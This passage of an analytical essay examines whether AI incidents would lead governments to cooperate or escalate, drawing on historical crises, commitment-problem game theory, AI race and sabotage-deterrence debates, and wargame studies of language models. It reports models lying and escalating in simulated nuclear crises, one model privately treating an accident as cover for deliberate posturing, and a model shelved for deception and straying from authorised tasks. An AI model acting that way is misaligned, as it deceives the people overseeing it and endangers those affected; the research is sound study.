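Some people think governments' responses to AI incidents will stay weak until a real disaster frightens them into doing better, and they usually cite Chernobyl. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, including the Soviet Union, adopted a convention that requires governments to notify one another promptly of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The convention lets each government decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

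Governments cooperated faster in the financial crisis of 2008. Just over three weeks after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed, six central banks cut interest rates on the same day. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, met for the first time, and China announced a spending programme worth about $586 billion. The G20 leaders also promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. By the following March the World Bank had found that 17 of the 20 members had restricted trade anyway, although nothing like the tariff war of the 1930s followed.

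Other shocks have strengthened people who already wanted a confrontation. In February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour and killed about 260 men. Spain, which ruled Cuba, proposed a joint investigation, and the United States refused. An American naval court then blamed a mine without saying who had laid it, much of the press blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by late April. In 1976 a team led by Admiral Hyman Rickover of the US Navy concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ship's ammunition. Experts still disagree about the cause, and Americans had other reasons to intervene in Cuba, where Spain was fighting a brutal war against rebels. But the *Maine* is uncomfortably similar to the hospital case, since both involve many deaths, an unknown cause and a rival's offer to help investigate.

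Covid-19 killed millions of people in countries of every kind, and it worsened relations between the United States and China. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the virus, and the next month China imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said the barley was unfairly priced, but many Australians saw the duties as punishment.

Nobody in the West thought the Soviet Union had blown up its own reactor to hurt them, and in 2008 hardly anyone believed a rival had caused the crash on purpose. Spain and China, however, both faced accusations of guilt or concealment. But Moscow concealed things in 1986 too, so suspicion cannot be the whole explanation. Relations before the shock also matter. Gorbachev was already seeking arms agreements when the reactor exploded. In 1931, when Austria's largest bank collapsed and threatened the rest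 of Europe, France would help only if Austria gave up a planned customs union with Germany.

These cases are too few and too different to show how often AI incidents lead to cooperation. They do suggest that cooperation would be more likely after patient deaths in Country B if the cause were clear within days and relations had already been improving. Mythos met the first condition, since Anthropic announced what the model could do and nobody had to guess who was responsible.

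Even when a disaster brings cooperation, it tends to come after the most dangerous days. The Chernobyl convention took five months. After Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, Washington and Moscow exchanged accusations for weeks. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union did not agree to connect their air traffic controllers over the North Pacific until July 1985. That agreement could help with the next lost airliner, but in the hospital case Country B has to decide within a few days, using whatever channel already exists.

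## Does a race for advanced AI remove the reasons to stop?

In the Hormuz crisis each government could, in principle, undo what it had done. A lead in AI may be harder to undo, since a government that paused might resume to find its rival strong enough to dictate terms. Both sides might still gain from a deal to slow down, but neither could be sure that the other would keep it after pulling ahead. Walter found this commitment problem in civil wars.

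Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. They also cannot learn to cooperate from experience, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed.

States seldom face anything so stark, and Fearon thinks a slower version matters more. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, when it has less to bargain with. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941, when they chose to fight before their oil ran out.

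### A two-period example

Suppose Country A is pulling ahead in AI while Country B falls behind. In each of two periods, they can divide a prize worth 1, such as markets or influence, by agreement or fight over it. Whoever wins a war takes the whole prize in both periods. A would win with probability p if they fought now and p′ if they fought later. War reduces each side's payoff by c₁ now or c₂ later.

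If B fights now, it expects 2(1 − p) − c₁. If it waits, the most A can do for it today is hand over the whole first prize, worth 1. A cannot promise much for tomorrow, because once it is stronger it will leave B only what B could get by fighting then, which is 1 − p′ − c₂. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2 − p′ − c₂, and B does better to fight now when

p′ − 2p > c₁ − c₂

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today (p) and 0.7 tomorrow (p′), and war costs each side 0.1 whenever it comes. B expects 1.3 from fighting now and at most 1.2 from waiting, so it attacks, and A expects 0.5. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 1.4 and A 0.6. But B would need all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's, and when tomorrow came A would have no reason to leave B more than 0.2. If p′ is 0.5 instead, waiting is worth up to 1.4 to B, so it does not attack.

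Raising the cost of war for both sides has surprisingly little effect.

| Cost of war to each side, now or later | B expects from fighting now | Most B can get by waiting, p′ = 0.7 | Most B can get by waiting, p′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A higher cost of war makes fighting now less attractive to B, but it also lets A leave B less tomorrow without provoking an attack. With p′ at 0.7, these effects cancel exactly until the cost reaches 0.3, when A can take all of tomorrow's prize. Beyond that point, a higher cost only makes fighting now less attractive, and at 0.4, a fifth of everything at stake, B no longer gains by attacking.

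The losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than that, so the example gives nuclear powers no reason to start one deliberately. It does give them a reason to try something less destructive, such as sabotage. They may also be tempted to fight if they expect a later war to be worse than an early one. If p′ is 0.5 and the losses from war are 0.1 now and 0.3 later, B fights after all.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) analyses a version in which the bargaining never ends and war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If both states are patient, B attacks whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning. When that chance rises from 0.3 to 0.7, B attacks unless war would destroy at least 29 per cent of what is at stake. Even the rise to 0.5, which did not lead to war over two periods, does so here if war would destroy less than 17 per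 cent, because one period's prize is small compared with those of the many periods that follow.

The speed of the shift matters too. Suppose there are three prizes, one in each period, war costs each side 0.1, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.4 before the second prize and to 0.7 before the last. In the first period, B expects 2.0 from fighting and can get up to 2.1 by waiting. In the second, it expects 1.1 from fighting and can get up to 1.2 by waiting. B therefore never attacks, although A ends up as strong as in the two-period case. Delaying the shift without making it gradual would not prevent war. If A's chance stayed at 0.3 and then jumped to 0.7 before the last prize, B would accept the first prize and attack in the second period.

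Fearon suggests that a rising state could also protect itself by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. But the thing given away may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. According to Powell, Fearon has shown elsewhere that states need not fight over such concessions if each one changes the balance only a little. Powell adds that a fairly large jump is needed to cause a war. Country A could hand over computing power in small amounts, but handing over a copy of its best model would shift the balance a lot at once.

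Fearon doesn't claim that fear of decline usually starts wars by itself. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans. But he thinks this mostly made German leaders more willing to take risks that they hoped would not lead to a general war.

### Would a shared catastrophe slow the race?

The example leaves out a danger both countries share. Either might build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and lose control of it. This danger would presumably make both more careful.

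Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared disaster may not stop a race for advanced AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that any deployment carries a 15 per cent risk of a disaster in which each country loses 10, and that the first country to deploy gains 1 if no disaster happens. If B waits while A deploys, B expects to lose 1.5. If B deploys first, it expects to lose only 0.65 (0.85 − 1.5). Deploying first would still be better by 0.85 if each country stood to lose 1,000, because B faces the same risk of disaster either way. Tan calls the conditions under which both sides rush into an expected loss the "suicide region". A bigger disaster enlarges this region because it worsens the expected outcome without changing the decision to deploy.

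Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, would not slow an AI race because the winner would still take everything.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the country that comes second faces the same chance of disaster whatever it does. Suppose instead that a rival close behind makes each country cut corners, so that the risk is 25 per cent when both race and 15 per cent when only A does. If B has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose about 2.1 by racing and 1.5 by waiting. It should race only if the loss from a disaster would be less than 3.75.

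Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. They find that pausing serves both states' interests once the perceived harm from losing control is high enough relative to the benefits of winning. If the perceived harm is somewhat lower, both states may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will exploit it, or the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited but growing. In one American poll they cite, 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

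Tan replies that an earlier model of this kind describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas the countries in Tan's model are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one side would stop if the other did. The evidence on that is mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, though Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion of investment. They also quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

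Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the winner's gains. Either would help inside a country with working courts. Between rival states, both face the commitment problem again, because the winner would have to pay or share after becoming too strong for anyone to force it to.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the temptation to attack a rising rival could be used to keep the peace. If one power were about to gain a commanding lead in AI, the others would sabotage its project by corrupting the training, hacking the computers or, as a last resort, bombing them. Knowing this, no power would rush to build superintelligence. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

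Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They think it is vulnerable because it would need data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, chips from a fragile supply chain, and companies with lax security. To make the threats less dangerous, they want governments to spell out a graduated series of responses, discuss what would trigger them, and eventually let each other verify what they are doing. In the two-period example, sabotage gives B a way to fight now with little loss to itself, and inspection could keep A's strength from rising so fast that B wants to fight.

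Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage gives a racing state little reason to stop, because it loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the programme, because it steers a state away from the riskiest methods and makes it spend money on protection. The reply works if the threat covers only recursion, since a state that held back would keep the rest of its AI industry. It is much weaker if the threat covers any attempt to lead.

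Several critics doubt that the threat could be carried out in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments cannot see a rival's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. *Refining MAIM* (David Abecassis, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) examines what deterrence would need, and according to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis warns that recursion might take only days or weeks. They answer that most projections say months or years, and that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous. It does, but it is a greater problem for MAIM, because a state that has promised to strike at a particular moment has to recognise that moment, while a state with no plan to attack can live with the uncertainty.

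Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. But a rival might have left the grid alone for many other reasons.

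They also say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. This is hard to reconcile with their plan to use small attacks to signal growing alarm, since a state whose data centre fails for no known reason receives no message.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues more bluntly that the basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. One alternative is to make the race less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making American AI systems more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could survive coming second for a while. They would not try to win the race or slow it.

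Hendrycks and Khoja's example of this sort of pre-emption was the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they published it, the United States and Israel began the air war that closed the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter them, and China does, so we should not expect the same sequence. But the Iranian case is not a reassuring precedent for the idea that repeated sabotage stays limited.

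### Is the race as fierce as the model assumes?

In the two-period example, war occurs only because A's strength jumps. If leads in AI are small and short-lived, B has little to fear from waiting.

The leads that outsiders can measure are small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found in October that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. These figures compare released models, and American companies have kept some of their strongest, such as Claude Mythos, from most of the world, so the gap between the two countries' best private systems could be larger.

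Hendrycks and Khoja think such figures don't capture what matters, since automating AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one. If the leader automates its research three months before its rival and then advances ten times as fast, the rival will be about 30 months of ordinary progress behind by the time it does the same. Whether research can speed up that much is disputed, and Rendall and colleagues note the argument that spies could make any lead short-lived.

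A small gap also reduces the reason to attack, because neither side expects to be at the other's mercy. But it increases the reason to hurry, since a little corner-cutting might be enough to win. Roussel and colleagues find that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and a study reviewed by Hatz finds that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. According to the same study, work on safety can backfire by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems. Close competition between the United States and China therefore makes a preventive strike less likely but an accident more likely.

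The gains from winning an AI race may be smaller than slogans about it imply. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy rather than a particular weapon. Buyers in many countries can benefit from AI whoever builds it, and anyone can download and run a model only months behind the best. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production, which slows the leader. If Jackson is right that the competition has several finish lines or none, there may be no point at which one country wins and the other loses.

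Fearon applies his own doubts to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or building a perfect missile defence, as some writers fear it could. If so, Country B's nuclear weapons limit what A can take from it tomorrow. In the example with war costing 0.1, B keeps the peace if it can count on more than 0.3 of tomorrow's prize.

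Rendall and colleagues also doubt that policymakers would start a war over something they still regard as science fiction, or that either power would attack a nuclear-armed rival for an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A government might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba. A race could also raise the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, ends in war.

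These are good reasons to think the model exaggerates. But if leaders in Washington and Beijing believe the winner takes everything, they will behave much as B does, even if the true prize is modest.

### Restraint among the companies

Companies are running much of this race, and in 2026 some of them showed signs of wanting to slow down. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short. The episode is evidence that a company will wait to fix a faulty product while its rivals keep working,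 but not that it would stop for long.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would move over time. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure for the limits, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower figure means a better model.

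Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within the week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and can add abilities without making the model better at predicting text.

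An agreement based on the wrong measure would redirect the race without slowing it. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to models' gains in ability in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge an American company that publishes as much as Anthropic does, Beijing and Washington will struggle to judge each other's secret projects by counting chips.

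AI companies can face antitrust suits even for talking about restraint. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

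Unlike Fearon's gunslingers, companies in one country have a government that can enforce rules on all of them. Washington could set a limit, inspect the laboratories and punish any company that broke the limit, so each company could slow down without trusting its competitors. It could not do this to companies in China, so Beijing would have to enforce the same limit there, and each government would need a way to check that the other was doing so.

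## Do speed and doubt about who acted leave time for restraint?

A blockade gives governments time to think, and everyone can see whose navy is stopping the ships. Ships take days to reach the line, and a captain who is unsure can radio home for orders. An AI agent could do its damage before any official read the first report, and it might leave no sign of who sent it. Speed matters because, as Richardson's equations showed, restraint that arrives late can fail, and the faster the moves come, the shorter the delay that can make it fail.

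People often fear that machines would answer machines before anybody could step in. This has already happened, in a financial market.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (bets on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than at the start.

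The main share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, according to the law firm Sidley. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Buyers came back and the price began to rise, while the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, a few of which sold for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

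The pause worked before anyone knew who or what had started the fall. Regulators blamed the fund's program in a report that October. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash, because they traded that day as they had on the previous three. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

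If the study is right, the danger came from how the programs reacted to one another, so testing each firm's software separately would have revealed nothing unusual.

### Trading halts

Since 1988 American exchanges had been able to halt the whole market, but only after a fall of at least 10 per cent, so the flash crash of May 2010 did not trigger a halt. In June 2010 regulators added a five-minute pause for individual stocks that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The SEC, the American market regulator, at first applied the pause only to companies in the S&P 500, then extended it to other listed shares a year later. Mistaken trades kept setting off these pauses, and in 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a moving band of prices. The new rules also lowered the threshold for halting the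 whole market to 7 per cent, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020.

In January 2016 China's stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when shares fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day when they fell 7 per cent. The regulator dropped the rule after it closed the market early on two of its first four days. Many traders seem to have rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in, although shares were already falling for other reasons. Expecting a pause can thus lead people to act sooner.

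Advisers to the American regulators also warned that a five-second pause might be too short if a big news event had moved the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Prices recovered in 2010 because little had happened to the companies, but in the hospital case patients would still be dead after the pause.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose halts for armies like those on financial exchanges. A treaty would define a measure of escalation based on things like the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, every AI weapon and planning system would pause or scale back its attacks, while surveillance continued. The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that no one can stop every force on a battlefield at once, as an exchange can stop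 its traders. An aggressor might also keep its moves just below the threshold. Each side would need to trust that the other's machines had really stopped, so the scheme would work best between governments that already trusted each other and had the least need for it.

### Language models playing heads of state

Armed forces have begun using language models to help with planning, so several researchers have tested how the models behave when they play states.

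Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight countries, all run by the same language model in each game. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to a nuclear strike, over 14 simulated days. They ran ten games for each combination of five models and three openings (a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack), 150 in all. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly later. Nuclear strikes were rare or absent for four of the models, but made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow human preferences.

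Starting the simulation with a cyberattack had no consistent effect on escalation. Compared with the scenario without an attack, average escalation scores were somewhat higher for two models and somewhat lower for three. The models tended to escalate whether or not anyone had attacked them.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the quiet version with a smaller model. Asking it to write down ways of reducing risk before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that it is too early to restrict such models in national security work. The result is less reassuring than this conclusion suggests, because an officer who wanted aggressive options could presumably shift the advice toward escalation just as easily.

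*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a harsher game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession.

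Time limits sharply changed how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 means tactical nuclear use and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different stories, so the stories may explain some of the change.

The games also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. After one of its own accidents, Claude wrote in its private reasoning that the rival's ignorance "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". This is close to Country B's worst fear about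 the hospitals, since a government that had caused an accident might decide to exploit the confusion.

Long games make it hard to see which facts drive a model's choice. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) instead used five short scenarios about invading or intervening in another country and varied seven facts in each, such as expected deaths, to produce 640 versions. GPT-4o-mini rated each version 100 times from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100, and the average was about 35. High public support at home raised the rating by 26 points and a good chance of victory by 23, while heavy civilian deaths lowered it by only 6.

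One of the seven facts was time pressure, a closing window of opportunity, which added about 1 point for GPT-4o-mini. Chupilkin then gave one scenario to four other models, and the closing window added 19 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Average ratings ranged from 2 to 39 across models, and a better chance of victory made Claude Sonnet 3.5 less willing to invade, though Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent.

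### What can such games tell us about governments?

We can learn little directly from tests of AI models in nuclear crises, because the results depend so heavily on the set-up. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put single multiple-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Payne found nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, partly because each game gave the models many chances to choose it. His games averaged about 31 choices between the two players, and a 2 per cent chance at each choice would produce at least one nuclear strike in about 47 per cent of games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the models and the rules. All of Payne's games ended with a winner, so a model that conceded was accepting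 defeat, whereas two real governments can often accept a compromise.

The models' answers are also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, the five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option on some tries but not others. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test that gave nine models an identical decision, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

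Such games are useful for finding out, before a crisis, whether a defence ministry's advisory software gives a different answer each time someone asks, or becomes more warlike when the question includes a deadline. They don't test whether a frightened president would take its advice. Developers have also replaced most of the models tested with newer ones, which could behave better or worse.

### Games with human players

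In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with people directly. They recruited 214 national security experts and had them advise the American president, in 48 teams, during a simulated confrontation near the Taiwan Strait. In the second half of the simulation, an American AI weapon misfired and killed or injured members of China's maritime militia.

Most teams chose aggressive measures after the accident, even though they knew the weapon had malfunctioned. Teams that had been aggressive before the accident were aggressive again 94 per cent of the time, and teams that had tried to calm things down turned aggressive 65 per cent of the time. Their choices depended on whether China seemed to want escalation or the status quo. If experts behave this way after an accident that is plainly their own side's fault, a government whose citizens have died is unlikely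 to show much patience.

The models only partly matched the human teams. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did, while the more advanced GPT-4 did so for only 10 and GPT-4o for 9. Describing the imaginary players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices, so these models were poor stand-ins for a particular leader.

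*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, with many autonomous weapons on both sides. To show resolve, players changed how much freedom their machines had, which resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. At one point, systems the players had set to act on their own used force in a situation the players had not foreseen and in which they did not want force used. One game can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

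Those who would respond to an AI incident seem to have little to guide them. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran an exercise about a suspected loss of control at an AI laboratory with signs of foreign interference. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's account of the exercise, gives no measured results, but one participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. In the exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, players at least agreed on some defensive steps before they knew whom to blame.

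### Why cyberattacks rarely lead to war

The strongest evidence against runaway escalation is that states have broken into each other's computers for decades, often without anyone being sure at first who was responsible, and military retaliation has been very rare. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that this is partly because a damaging attack on a chosen target usually takes long preparation, so governments can seldom answer in kind at once. They add that the effects tend to be limited and temporary, and that secrecy lets both governments avoid a public test of will.

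Cyberattacks can replace more violent attacks. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had Americans read about attacks that did similar damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation when the means was a cyberattack. People seem to put cyberattacks in a separate category even when the harm is the same, which should help a leader who wants to hold back. But survey answers are a weak guide to how a country would react after a real attack had killed patients.

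Three well-known attacks show how slowly governments have responded.

| Attack | What it did | Time until Washington publicly blamed a state | Main American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | Wiped computers and leaked private emails | 25 days (North Korea) | Sanctions |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Locked more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries | 7 months (North Korea) | Criminal charges and sanctions |
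| NotPetya, June 2017 | Cost companies worldwide about $10 billion | Nearly 8 months (Russia) | Sanctions, later criminal charges |

WannaCry is the closest match to the hospital case. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, and officials estimated that the health service had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Britain suspected a nuclear-armed state and had good reason to be angry, but it responded only with a public accusation.

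Secrecy can also limit a shooting war. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew and kept quiet, partly because they feared that the public would demand a wider war. Their silence let both governments keep pretending that they were not fighting each other. By contrast, the accusation was public when Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, but Beijing's denial still left the American and Chinese governments free to move on.

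This record has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. States mostly chose these operations because they expected them not to provoke a war, but nobody makes that judgment before an accident. Also, no cyberattack has openly killed large numbers of people, so nobody knows whether states would still refrain from military force if one did. The clearest case of bombing in response to hacking, Israel's strike in May 2019 on a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, came during fighting that had already begun.

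Doubt can also frighten people into acting. In 1962 the captain of the submarine B-59 could not tell signalling from an attack and apparently called for his nuclear torpedo.

### Which would a serious AI incident resemble?

The flash crash took minutes because both the first move and the reactions to it were automatic. WannaCry's damage spread within hours, but people decided how to respond, and they took months. So the speed of an AI incident does not by itself determine the speed of the crisis that follows. The hospital case is closer to WannaCry, because it begins with one agent acting and people on the other side deciding what to do.

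That would change if governments let software retaliate. Suppose two automated systems each respond to an attack with 20% more force, and each response takes two seconds. After one minute and 30 responses, the force would have grown about 240-fold, before any minister had intervened. Governments can avoid this by automating only defensive moves, such as disconnecting a network, and leaving retaliation to people. But both sides would have to do so, and a government that feared losing in the first minute would be tempted to automate retaliation too.

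An agent that is still running would weaken the restraining effect of doubt even if people made every decision. Suppose Country B thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Punishing a guilty Country A would be worth 10 to it, and punishing an innocent one would cost it 30. Retaliation is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, and B should hold back unless it is more than 75 per cent sure of A's guilt. Now suppose the agent does 4 worth of damage a day, tracing it will take a week, and disabling A's data centres would stop it at once whoever was responsible. The strike saves 28, so it is worth 18, and it would pay even if B were only slightly more than 5 per cent sure. (These figures are invented.)

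B knows no more about who acted than before, but it can no longer justify waiting. If B had another way to stop the agent, the 28 would drop out and the threshold would return to 75 per cent. The exchange in Chicago did something like this when it halted trading without asking who was selling. In the hospital case, the closest equivalent is a company that rents out the computers the agent runs on. It could suspend the accounts within minutes without accusing any government, if someone told it which accounts to suspend and the agent had not copied itself elsewhere.

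WannaCry stopped spreading in much the same way. Within hours of the outbreak, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the program checked for an unregistered web address, and he registered it. He hadn't known that the program would stop spreading once it could reach the address. The developers of an agent could build in such a switch on purpose and tell a rival government where to find it, if they were willing to let that government switch off their product.
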